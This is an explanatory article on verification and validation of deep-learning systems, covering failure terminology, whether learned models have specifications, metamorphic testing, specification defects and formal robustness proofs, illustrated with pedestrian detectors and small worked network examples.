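# Verification and Validation of Deep Learning Systems, and How Their Failures Are Classified

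## Learned systems, failures and the two kinds of check

Verification and validation are two checks that engineers make on a product before people rely on it. Verification compares the product with its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to determine whether a given behaviour meets it. Validation compares the product, or the specification, with what people need in the conditions where they will use the product. Engineers developed both checks for machines and programs whose behaviour someone had designed step by step.

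In deep learning, developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights inside a many-layered network until its answers fit the examples. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) observe in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review for the car industry, that engineers no longer write all of a system's behaviour in source code, and that a modern network may hold hundreds of millions of weights. Nobody can check such a network by reading it the way a reviewer reads a program. When it fails, the cause may be the code, the examples or the learning method, and each needs a different repair.

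### The parts of a learned system

A learned system is a product whose behaviour comes partly from a model trained on data. The system includes the code and hardware around that model. An ordinary example, with illustrative figures, is a car that brakes for pedestrians. A camera behind the windscreen takes twenty pictures a second. A program resizes each picture and passes it to a neural network, which returns a list of rectangles, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how much its contents look like a pedestrian. A second program drops every rectangle that scores below 0.5, tracks the others from picture to picture, and applies the brakes once a person has appeared in the car's path in three of the last five pictures.

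The network began as an arrangement of layers filled with random weights. Its training data were street pictures in which people had drawn a rectangle around each pedestrian. These rectangles are the labels. The training code is a conventional program that loads the pictures, runs the learning algorithm and saves the result. The learning algorithm computes the network's answers for a batch of pictures, measures how far they are from the labels, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the gap. One step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *w* is all the weights, *L*(*w*) is the average gap, η is a small step size, and ∇*L*(*w*) is the slope of the average gap with respect to each weight. After many thousands of steps, the developers stop and keep the trained weights.

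Before training starts, developers fix settings known as hyperparameters, such as the number and width of the layers and the step size. Engineers who took part in workshops with Borg and colleagues described network design as largely trial and error, often starting from a well-known architecture. They also agreed that the training data must match the place of use, down to the position, orientation and aperture of the cameras and even the country. A car maker can therefore make a detector less reliable by moving the camera from the windscreen to the bumper, even if the network's weights stay the same. For this reason, the whole product needs to be checked. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), a joint standard from three engineering standards bodies, defines a system at least this broadly and lists data and humans among its possible elements, alongside hardware and software.

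A detector can miss a real object or report one that isn't there. The same workshops discussed a camera that detects animals. If it misses an animal, the car may hit it, and if it raises a false alarm, the car may brake hard and be hit from behind. Pedestrian detection involves the same trade-off. If the developers lower the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the car will miss fewer people but brake more often for shadows and signposts.

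Suppose the car maker's written requirements cover daytime driving on city streets, in dry weather or rain. Under these conditions, the system must report at least 99 of every 100 people standing or walking 5 to 40 metres ahead, and it may brake without cause at most once every 10,000 kilometres. This is a specification for the product, but whether the network inside it has its own specification is disputed.

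### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had carefully defined terms for system failures and their causes well before deep learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to infer it from the evidence.

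A fault does not always lead to a failure. It stays dormant until some input activates it and produces an error. The error may then cause no failure, because the system overwrites the bad value, never uses it, or has a second source of the same information.

Suppose the people who labelled the training pictures drew no rectangle around anyone under an umbrella. That omission is a fault, and training carries it into the weights, because the algorithm lowers the network's scores wherever the labels show no pedestrian. The fault has no effect in dry weather. In the rain, the network gives a woman under an umbrella a score of 0.3, and the filter drops her. The car's internal list of people nearby is now wrong, which is an error. If she tilts the umbrella back and scores 0.8 in the next three pictures, the car adds her to its list within a fifth of a second and brakes in time. If the umbrella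 stays down, the car keeps driving towards her, which is a failure.

Whether something is an "error" or a "failure" also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Avižienis and colleagues treat each component as a system in its own right, and one component's failure is an external fault for the next. The score of 0.3 is therefore a failure of the network even when the car as a whole performs correctly.

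One wrong answer is usually enough to show that a conventional program has a bug. A sorting program that returns a single list out of order is faulty, because its specification covers every list. The pedestrian detector's specification tolerates one miss in a hundred, so a single miss does not show that the detector violates it. If a test includes 10,000 pedestrians and the cases are independent, a detector exactly at the permitted limit would miss 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. (Successive pictures of the same person are not independent, so the test has to count people rather than pictures.) It would be unsurprising for such a detector to miss 104, but 150 misses would be five standard deviations above the average and strong evidence that the detector falls short of its specification. Avižienis and colleagues call such a shortfall a dependability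 failure, which occurs when a system suffers service failures more often, or more severely, than is acceptable.

A single wrong prediction can also occur without a fault in the network. A van may hide all of a person but one shoe, so that no method could detect the person in that image. The test label may also be wrong, for example if a labeller marked a statue as a person and the network correctly did not.

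The total can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the detector misses 95 of the 10,000, which is within the limit, but 40 of those 95 are among the 100 people in the test who carried umbrellas. At the permitted rate, the expected number of misses in that group is one. The pattern points to a fault even though the product has met its requirement, and only someone who sorted the misses by circumstance would find it.

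### The two questions

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished the two checks with a pair of questions that people in the field still repeat. For verification, the question is "Am I building the product right?" and for validation it is "Am I building the right product?"

The formal definitions of verification and validation are more alike. The shared vocabulary of systems and software engineering (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017) defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Its leading definition of validation begins the same way, but the evidence must confirm that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application" have been met. A note to the verification entry adds that a system could meet its stated requirements and still be unsuitable for the people who operate it. A note to the validation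 entry allows several validations of one product if it has several intended uses. The current edition of IEEE's standard on verification and validation (IEEE, 2025) keeps the same division. Verification determines whether the products of each development activity conform to the requirements of that activity, while validation determines whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs.

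Each check can be done with more than one technique. The entry for *verification* in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), lists inspections, alternative calculations and document reviews as acceptable evidence, so running the product on test inputs is only one way to verify it.

*Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter on safety standards, distinguishes the two checks in a way that suits the car industry well. One company sells a box that performs some general task, and verifies that the box performs it. A second company wants to build the box into a particular system, and validates that it will perform the task under that system's conditions. The supplier of a pedestrian detector is like the first company, and the car maker is like the second. The supplier can show that its detector finds 99 out of 100 people in an agreed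 set of pictures. The car maker has to establish whether the detector will do so behind a tinted windscreen in Lisbon.

Scientists who simulate physical systems make a similar distinction. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that verification means solving the equations correctly and validation means solving the correct equations. Their running example is a glacier in Greenland. The full equations for ice flow take a lot of computation to solve, so modellers often use a simplified set. A neural network can learn from solutions of the simplified set to predict the speed of the ice from its thickness and its friction with the ground. Modellers can verify the network by comparing its output with solutions of the equations it is meant to reproduce. They can validate it by checking how closely its predictions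 agree with the glacier's movement, as measured over the past decade.

Measurements never cover everything. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), distinguishes the validation domain, the conditions in which somebody has compared a model with observations, from the domain of intended use. For example, a modeller who wants to predict rush-hour traffic should not validate the model with data from a quiet Sunday morning. For the glacier model, the two domains differ in time, because the model is meant to forecast ice loss by 2100 and the observations end today.

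The analogy with the pedestrian detector holds for validation but is weaker for verification. Modellers can find the right answer for any input to the glacier network by solving its underlying equations. No equation defines a pedestrian, so the detector's developers have only the labels that people drew by hand on a finite number of pictures.

### Three uses of "validation"

In its first use, which comes from Boehm's question, "validation" means checking fitness for purpose. This includes checking the specification as well as the product, though Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word for checking the specification.

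Machine-learning developers use "validation" in a much narrower sense. They divide their labelled pictures into perhaps 80,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They then train forty versions of the network with different hyperparameters and keep the version that scores best on the validation set. This is tuning, which is part of building the product. The best of forty scores is partly luck and so overstates how good that version is, which is why developers hold back the test set for a final measurement. None of this tests whether the product meets the need it was built for. All three sets usually come from the same cameras, streets and labellers. If the labellers ignored people under umbrellas throughout, a network that ignores them too will score better on the validation set.

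Safety engineers have a third usage, which comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* explains that validation in this standard means demonstrating that the system meets its safety requirements specification in all respects. Boehm would call this verification of the finished system. The definition also covers formal proof, because a mathematical demonstration that software satisfies its safety requirements is the kind of objective evidence it requires. However, the standard makes testing the main method for software and allows analysis as a supplement. The chapter strongly opposes that ranking. It quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", and argues that software that runs continuously and must almost never fail would need an impractical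 amount of statistical testing.

Reference works also use "validation" ambiguously. ISO/IEC/IEEE record five senses of the word, and one is the process of determining whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is nearly their own definition of verification. So a buyer learns very little when a supplier reports that it has "validated" a pedestrian detector. The supplier may have tested it on city streets for a year, assembled a safety case against a written specification, or picked the best of forty training runs.

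### Four outcomes

If validation means checking fitness for the need, a product can pass both verification and validation, fail both, or pass only one.

In one example, a car fails both verification and validation. The developers trained the network on images with colours in the order red, green, blue, but the car's software supplies them as blue, green, red. In the acceptance test, the detector misses 8 people in 100, far outside its specification. On the road, the test drivers keep having to step in and brake.

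The developers correct the colour order, add the missing labels for people under umbrellas and retrain the detector. It now misses 60 of 10,000 pedestrians and stays within its limit for needless braking. The car maker then runs prototypes with trained drivers for several months in the cities where it plans to sell the car, and finds that they brake when a careful driver would. The car passes both checks, but the second covers only those cities and months, so a buyer who takes the car somewhere with different streets and clothing is outside the validation domain.

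Suppose that the prototypes had failed to brake for a man in a wheelchair. The specification covers only people who "stand or walk", so he does not count towards the 99 in 100. The detector could miss every wheelchair user in the city and still pass verification, although it would fail validation. Avižienis and colleagues recognise that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to users, which exposes a fault in the specification. They add that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, through its consequences. Under the IEC 61508 usage, however, the car would pass both checks, because both measure it against the same document. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* objects that if "requirements" means the written specification, engineers have no word for a system that fulfils it but does not meet the need.

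A system can also fail verification and still do what its user needs. Suppose a university buys the same detector, with a cheaper lens, for a campus shuttle that never exceeds 20 kilometres an hour. This copy misses so many people at distances between 35 and 40 metres that its overall detection rate drops to 97 in 100, and it fails verification. But at that speed the shuttle covers less than 3 metres in a half-second delay and needs about 3 more to stop under firm braking, so a person 35 metres away is in no danger, and the shuttle detects everyone who comes nearer in good time. A trial on the campus shows that it does what the university needs. ISO/IEC/IEEE do have a term for accepting such a system, "waiver", which means a written authorisation to accept an item that departs from its requirements but is still suitable for use. The university could also rewrite the specification for a slow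 vehicle, which would be more honest if it means to buy ten more.

### Three classes of cause

Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, including whether a fault arises in development or in use and whether it is in hardware or software, and find 31 likely combinations. Most faults in a learned model would fall into their broad group of development faults, which is too coarse for someone who has to repair the model. A common scheme divides these faults into three classes.

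A code defect is a fault in the programs that prepare the data, train the model or run it, such as the reversed colours. A data deficiency is a fault in the training data, such as wrong labels, missing kinds of case or misleading correlations. The unlabelled umbrellas are an example. An algorithmic limit is a shortfall that remains even when the code is correct and the data are adequate, because of the model class or the training method. For example, a network that receives one still picture at a time cannot measure how fast a pedestrian is moving, however many pictures its developers label.

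The failure to detect the man in the wheelchair does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. It comes from a specification defect, which is a requirement that is wrong, missing or incomplete. More pictures of wheelchair users in the training data would probably correct the behaviour, but the fault is not a data deficiency, because the developers had supplied data for everything the specification required. Until somebody corrects the specification, the next detector built to it can pass its tests and make the same mistake.

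## Whether a learned model has a specification to be checked against

The car maker's requirement that the product detect 99 people in 100 does not determine which rectangles the network should return for a particular picture. Kästner (2025) argues in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products with learned components, that if nobody can write a requirement for the network itself, engineers have nothing to verify it against and can only validate it.

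ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for car electronics, implicitly assumes that developers have specified everything a component does. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports a common view in the literature that perception cannot be fully specified except by defining a training set. If so, engineers cannot fully verify a pedestrian detector, and the standard's method does not fit it.

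### Kästner's argument

Kästner asks, "Correct with regard to what?" For conventional software, the answer is a specification. His example is a function, next_date, that takes a year, month and day and returns the following day. Under its specification, the function must follow the Gregorian calendar and give an error message for dates that do not exist. It must return 29 February for 28 February 2020, but 1 March for 28 February 1900, because 1900 was not a leap year. As with the sorting program, a single wrong date is a bug. If the customer turns out to need the Hebrew calendar, the function is still correct but of no use to them. Validation would catch this mismatch, while verification would catch errors such as a mishandled leap year.

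Kästner's next premise is that developers use machine learning where nobody can write such a specification. He imagines a function, hasCancer, that takes a radiology image, the patient's age and other medical information, and returns yes or no. Its description, "determine whether the radiology image shows signs of cancer", names the task but gives no rule for deciding whether "yes" is right for a given image. If radiologists could write a complete rule, programmers could implement it without training a model. Developers do have images with known diagnoses, and he allows that these could count as a partial or implicit specification, but they contain no rule that covers new patients.

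Kästner concludes that judging a model is a matter of validation. Developers can ask whether a model makes enough useful predictions for its purpose, which he calls its fit, but not whether it is correct. A cancer model that classifies 90 percent of test images correctly might be pretty good, but a test suite that failed at the first misread image would reject almost any model. He compares such models to Newton's laws, which give wrong answers near the speed of light but work well at everyday speeds.

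He therefore advises against the term "model bug" and prefers to talk about a model's fit or accuracy. Others share his unease about the word "bug". ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a report from a European standards body, records Borg's proposal to call any gap between the actual and desired behaviour of such a system a "snag", and a snag that comes from inadequate training data a "dug".

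The argument does not depend on randomness. An engineer who times a web search a thousand times gets a better estimate of its usual speed. But most trained models always return the same answer for the same input, so running hasCancer a thousand times on one scan gives no further information about whether the patient has cancer.

### Training as requirements engineering

Kästner compares training a model to requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a product should do. A requirements engineer interviews users, reconciles their conflicting wishes and generalises from their answers to a written specification, which programmers then implement. Training also generalises, from examples to a rule. Kästner therefore likens training to writing the specification rather than the code, and treats the learned model as a specification derived from data.

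The step that corresponds to coding is then nearly automatic, because a tool packages the trained weights into a program that runs them. Engineers can verify that program in the ordinary way, for example by checking that the detector returns the same rectangles on the car's chip as on the computer that trained it. The underlying machine-learning libraries also have specifications, and their developers test them much like other software.

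The comparison helps show where a model's gaps come from. A developer who never collects pictures of wheelchair users may train a detector that misses them, just as a requirements engineer who never talks to wheelchair users may write a specification that ignores them. But users can read a specification and object to it. Kästner concedes that most learned models are hard to interpret, which arguably makes them harder to validate than a written specification.

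If the comparison is taken literally and the model is the specification, the detector conforms to it by definition, and the missing labels for people under umbrellas become a specification defect rather than a data deficiency. It is more useful to keep the car maker's written document as the specification, because it covers everyone who stands or walks, with or without an umbrella, and engineers can therefore count each person the detector misses as a violation.

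### Partial specifications

People can write requirements that any acceptable pedestrian detector should meet, even if nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) argues that specification and verification can reduce the risk of dangerous unintended behaviour in learned models. In one of its examples, from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers compared scans of infected patients with a common set of chest scans that came from children, and their models learned to distinguish adults from children. Requiring the models to also tell infected adults from uninfected adults would have exposed the mistake, without anyone having to define what Covid-19 looks like in a scan.

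*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends the same approach for cars. It accepts that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable" and proposes that the standard relax its requirement for a complete specification but still require partial ones where possible. Its example is a rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.74 metres) tall, which software can use to filter out false alarms.

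To apply the rule, the software needs the distance to the object, perhaps from radar. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object's height in metres is roughly its height in pixels multiplied by its distance in metres and divided by 1,000. A rectangle 200 pixels tall around something 20 metres away therefore encloses an object 4 metres tall, and the software can discard it. (A performer on high stilts would break the rule, so even this modest requirement could be wrong during a street festival.)

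The physics of movement provides another bound. At twenty frames a second, a sprinter running at 10 metres a second covers half a metre between frames. If the tracking program reports that a pedestrian moved 5 metres between frames, it has probably confused two people or followed a false detection.

Extending such bounds into a full definition is much harder. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a specification in formal logic needs a vocabulary, whereas a perception network receives only an array of pixels. If an engineer specifies that a pedestrian has a head above a torso, somebody has to define "head" in terms of pixels, which is about as hard as the original problem. The paper suggests specification languages better suited to images, as long as their meaning is formally defined and a computer can draw inferences from them. One candidate is a model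 that describes a person as an arrangement of movable parts.

Kästner does not deny any of this and describes such requirements as partial specifications, but he disagrees about how much they establish. A detector that never reported anyone would satisfy both the height limit and the speed limit. Such limits can show that some answers are wrong, but a specification must also state how many people the detector has to find.

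### Accuracy on a stated population

Engineers can check a requirement such as "at least 95 percent accuracy on this population". Kästner's own book includes an automated test that fails unless a model's accuracy on labelled data exceeds 0.9. Passing such a test is evidence that the model fulfils a specified requirement, so the test counts as verification under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition.

Kästner anticipates this objection and replies that "some notion of a probabilistic specification" would not supply what is missing, because developers would still have no rule for deciding which answer is right for any given image. That is true, but a specification can be checkable without covering each case separately, as the car maker's limit of one miss in a hundred is. Kästner's conclusion therefore holds for a model's individual answers but not for its error rate, which engineers can verify.

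Someone still has to justify the required accuracy and the population on which it is measured. If 5 percent of the patients at a screening clinic have cancer, a model that always answers "no" is 95 percent accurate but useless. A model that meets the requirement at one hospital can also fail it at another with older scanners, even though the model has not changed.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) gives an example of a more detailed requirement for a model that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles. The requirement specifies the share of the test data that comes from each combination of weather and time of day, and the performance required for each.

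| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians the model must classify correctly | Vehicles the model must classify correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

If the pedestrians in the test data are spread across the four conditions in these proportions, the required average for pedestrians is 88 percent. Suppose a model classifies 99 percent of pedestrians correctly by day and 72 percent by night. Its average is 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 72, or 88.2 percent, so the model would meet a single requirement of 88 percent. But at night it falls 13 percentage points short of the table's requirement.

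The figures in the table and the reasons for them are only illustrations. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that pedestrians might take priority on fine days because there are many of them, and vehicles on rainy nights for the same reason. A road-safety officer could object that a person in dark clothes on a wet road is in more danger and should have the higher figure. Testing the model cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what the specification should require. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the field still needs a systematic process for modelling the requirements of machine-learning systems, and proposes one.

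### Data as specification

Kuwajima and colleagues also suggest treating the test data as the requirements specification, which defines what the model must do, and the training data as the design specification, which guides how it learns to do it. When developers split one set of images into training and test data in the usual way, the two parts resemble each other, but nobody has established how either relates to the conditions in which people will use the model.

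Kuwajima and colleagues propose that the customer and developer first agree on those conditions, then collect test data to match them. The developer would choose the training data separately, to make the model perform well on the test. If rainy nights made up a tenth of the agreed test data and the model performed poorly on them, the developer could make them a third of the training data without changing the requirement. After release, engineers would compare the data the model receives in use with the agreed test data, because conditions can change.

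This makes the requirement concrete, but a set of test pictures specifies answers only for the pictures it contains. A program that had stored every test picture with its label would pass the test but be useless on any other picture. So the test data can represent the requirement only if they are a fair sample of a stated population and the developers have not trained the model on them.

Mistakes in a specification made of data are also hard to find. Challa, Niu and Johnson, in *Faulty Requirements Made Valuable*, observe that traditional quality criteria for requirements, such as unambiguity, and traditional methods of finding faults, such as inspection, apply less well to data. A reviewer who reads that the detector must find people who "stand or walk" may quickly ask about wheelchairs, but a reviewer looking through 10,000 street pictures is less likely to notice that none of them contains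 one.

ETSI's report expresses doubt that anyone could fully fix this for an "open context" such as road traffic. Because people cannot completely describe the conditions the system will meet, they cannot completely describe its purpose, and so they cannot specify when the data are complete. A list of known hazards can help developers check what their test data cover. Kuwajima and colleagues point to a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision, though it includes only hazards that somebody has thought of.

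### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

To score a test, engineers need to know the right answer. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. For next_date, a tester can consult a calendar. A test car that takes twenty pictures a second collects 576,000 in an eight-hour day, and none comes with a record of where the people are. Human labellers can mark the people in a sample of the pictures, but they work slowly and make mistakes.

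One alternative is to compare the detector with a second detector and examine the pictures on which they disagree. Kästner warns that models trained on the same data often make similar mistakes, so agreement is weak evidence that they are correct. Another alternative is to generate the pictures in a simulator, which records exactly where it placed each pedestrian, but simulated streets may lack the variety and distractions of real ones.

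A third way is to compare the model with itself. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a model's output should change when its input changes in a given way. Kästner writes the general form as

*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*g*(*x*)) for every input *x*,

where *f* is the model, *g* is the change to the input, and *h* is the change that should follow in the output. For example, cropping the machine's identification number out of the corner of a scan should not change a cancer prognosis, so *g* is the cropping and *h* leaves the answer as it is. A tester can check this without knowing whether the patient has cancer.

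For the pedestrian detector, *g* can be a left-to-right reflection. Reflecting a picture doesn't change who is in it, so the detector should find the same people, with their rectangles reflected. *h* is the reflection of the rectangles. If each picture is 1,280 pixels wide, *h* moves a rectangle that runs from column *a* to column *b* so that it runs from 1,280 − *b* to 1,280 − *a*, and leaves its top and bottom where they were.

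In one unlabelled picture, the detector returns a rectangle from column 300 to column 360 with a score of 0.8. The tester reflects the picture and runs the detector again, expecting a rectangle from column 920 to column 980 with a similar score. The detector returns one in the right place but with a score of 0.4, which is below the car's threshold. One of the two results must be wrong, but the tester doesn't know which. If there is a person in the picture, the detector missed them in the reflection, and if there is nobody, it raised a false alarm in the original.

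In practice, the tester would allow the rectangles to differ by a few pixels and count violations over many pictures. Kästner points out that developers seldom reject a model for a single violation of such a relation, and usually measure how often violations occur. Engineers can also prove that some relations hold for every input in a defined range.

Metamorphic relations have proved useful beyond image models. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) presents NOMOS, a language for writing requirements that relate several inputs and outputs of a model, and a program that searches for violations. The program found violations in models that classify images, judge the sentiment of text and recognise speech. Enişer also tested models that translate code between programming languages against 38 properties, and the models violated some of them. One property is that renaming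 a function's parameter should not change the number of parameters in the translation. A tester can check this without having a correct translation to compare with.

Passing a metamorphic test is much weaker evidence than failing one. If the detector misses a woman under an umbrella in both the original picture and its reflection, it passes because its answers are consistent. ETSI warns that a pass does not guarantee correctness.

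The relation may also be wrong. For a model that reads handwritten digits, ETSI suggests that flipping the image horizontally or vertically should not change the answer. But a flipped 2 looks much like a 5 (on a digital clock, it is exactly a 5), so a model that correctly read the flipped digit as a 5 would fail the test.

### Specification defects

A similar mistake in a product's requirements can injure someone. Yoav Hollander founded Foretellix, which helps companies verify and validate autonomous machines. In *Spec bugs* (2025), he thinks that spec bugs, his name for specification defects, may be the biggest killer in AI-based autonomous systems.

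Hollander's main example is a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. He supposes that nobody had considered a stationary robot a possible danger. Engineers usually regard stopping as a machine's safe response to uncertainty.

Suppose the robot's specification limited its speed to 6 kilometres an hour and required it to stay still whenever a person was within a metre. The robot would have met both requirements while the woman waited in the road, and it would have passed a test of the same situation however many times the test was repeated.

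Proving that the robot met its specification would not have helped either. Let *B* be the set of everything the robot can do, *S* the set of behaviours that its specification permits, and *N* the set of behaviours that people find acceptable. Verification can at best show that *B* lies inside *S*, but people need *B* to lie inside *N*. Standing in front of the wheelchair user is in *S* but not in *N*, so comparing *B* with *S* cannot reveal the problem.

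Hollander gives other examples from systems that people had specified with care. A military targeting device reset its coordinates after a battery change, and soldiers who used it called a fatal air strike on themselves. Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws that let an attacker infer secret data from traces left in a processor's cache. Engineers often prove security properties formally, but a proof covers only the properties someone has chosen to state, and this danger went unnoticed for about twenty years.

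He thinks the problem is worse for learned systems because their developers often start with almost no specification. A team that trains one network to drive a whole car may begin with little more than an instruction to imitate good human drivers and be safer than they are. The team then adds scenarios and checks as it finds problems, and these gradually come to serve as the specification.

Hollander argues that nobody can list all such defects beforehand, even though they look obvious once found. After the incident, a company can add a rule against blocking the way onto the pavement. It can also ask when else standing still would be dangerous. Hollander imagines, for example, a driverless car that stays parked in the path of a tsunami.

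He recommends running large numbers of simulated scenarios that combine several unusual conditions. Such a combination occurred when a driverless Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine that was on the wrong side of the road and running a red light. A simulator can produce scenes like this, but an automated check based only on the written requirements will pass any behaviour they permit. *Testing ML-based Systems* (Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta, 2021) therefore defines testing as a comparison with the state people are aiming for, so it can also uncover errors in the specification. For the delivery robot, this could mean asking a wheelchair user to watch the simulated runs and say which would have left her stuck in the road.

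## Verification: proving a property of a trained network

If engineers can state a property precisely enough, a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that a trained network has it for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. Simulation, by contrast, shows only how the network behaves in the runs performed, however many there are.

Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* why security depends on verification. If testing finds *n* inputs on which a model fails, then *n* is a lower bound on the number of such inputs. Ruling out an attack requires an upper bound, because an attacker can send inputs that the testers never tried.

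The argument is weaker for ordinary accidents, because testing can bound their rate. If a detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent pictures drawn at random from the streets where it will work, its error rate there is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only for randomly drawn pictures. An attacker chooses the inputs, and one bad input in a billion is enough if the attacker can find it and send it repeatedly.

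### The formal problem

A trained network is a function *f* that turns one list of numbers, *x*, into another, *f*(*x*). A verification problem consists of the network, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*.

An input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y* is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim.

Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. Suppose a network labels a picture *x*₀ "pedestrian". Let *X* be every picture in which no pixel value differs from *x*₀ by more than δ, and let *Y* be every output in which "pedestrian" has the highest score. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ within a distance δ if every picture in *X* produces an output in *Y*. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. If each may rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same,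 *X* contains 3 to the power of 12,288 pictures, too many to check one at a time.

A second kind of property comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The five inputs to each network are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system then gives the advisory with the lowest score.

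*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks. In one, *X* contains every situation in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at 960 feet a second or more, while the network's own aircraft flies at 980 feet a second or more. *Y* contains every output in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can give bad advice in situations that fall between the simulated ones.

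This property covers a whole class of dangerous encounters, whereas local robustness covers only inputs close to one image. People could write it because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning, unlike a single pixel value.

### A small proof

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and it computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

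*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = 0.3 − *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The claim is that *y* > 0 for every permitted input. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. It is active when *z* is positive and inactive otherwise.

The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the smallest and largest values that each quantity could take. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so *h*₂ also lies between 0 and 0.2. Therefore *y* is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

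This bound does not establish whether *y* is always positive or sometimes negative. It is loose because the calculation allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to reach 0.2 together, but *h*₁ reaches 0.2 only when *x*₂ is 0.4, and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is 0.6.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the looseness.

| Case | Formula for *y* | Smallest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂, so *h*₁ = 0 | 0.3 − *h*₂ | 0.1 |
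| *x*₁ > *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1, so *h*₂ = 0 | 0.3 − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 0.1 |
| *x*₁ > *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1 | 1.3 − 2*x*₁ | 0.1 |

Every permitted input falls into one of the three cases, so *y* is at least 0.1 throughout *X*, which proves the claim. The bound cannot be any higher, because the input *x*₁ = 0.6, *x*₂ = 0.5 gives exactly 0.1. That input would be a counterexample to the claim *y* > 0.15.

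### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Verifiers apply the same two ideas to much larger networks. Interval bound propagation computes a range of possible values for every neuron, layer by layer. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues point out in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019) that it is fast enough to use during training, so developers can train a network to have tight bounds.

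A tighter method keeps a linear formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. When *z* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) is never more than 0.5*z* + 0.1, which is the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Applying this to both neurons gives

*h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.1 = *x*₁ − 0.3.

The *x*₂ terms cancel, which they could not do in interval arithmetic because it had already discarded them. So *y* ≥ 0.6 − *x*₁ ≥ 0. This lower bound improves on −0.1 but still falls just short of proving that *y* > 0.

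Branch and bound combines these quick bounds with splitting. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound is good enough, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each half. In the example, it might split on whether *h*₁ is active. The inactive half needs no further splitting, because interval arithmetic gives *y* ≥ 0.1 there. The active half needs one more split, on *h*₂, which gives the three cases in the table rather than all four combinations of the two neurons' states.

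The verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of *x*₂ into four strips, each 0.05 wide, interval arithmetic alone gives *y* ≥ 0.05 in every strip. Splitting works well for a network with five inputs, like those in ACAS Xu, but cutting each of 12,288 pixel values in half would produce 2 to the power of 12,288 pieces.

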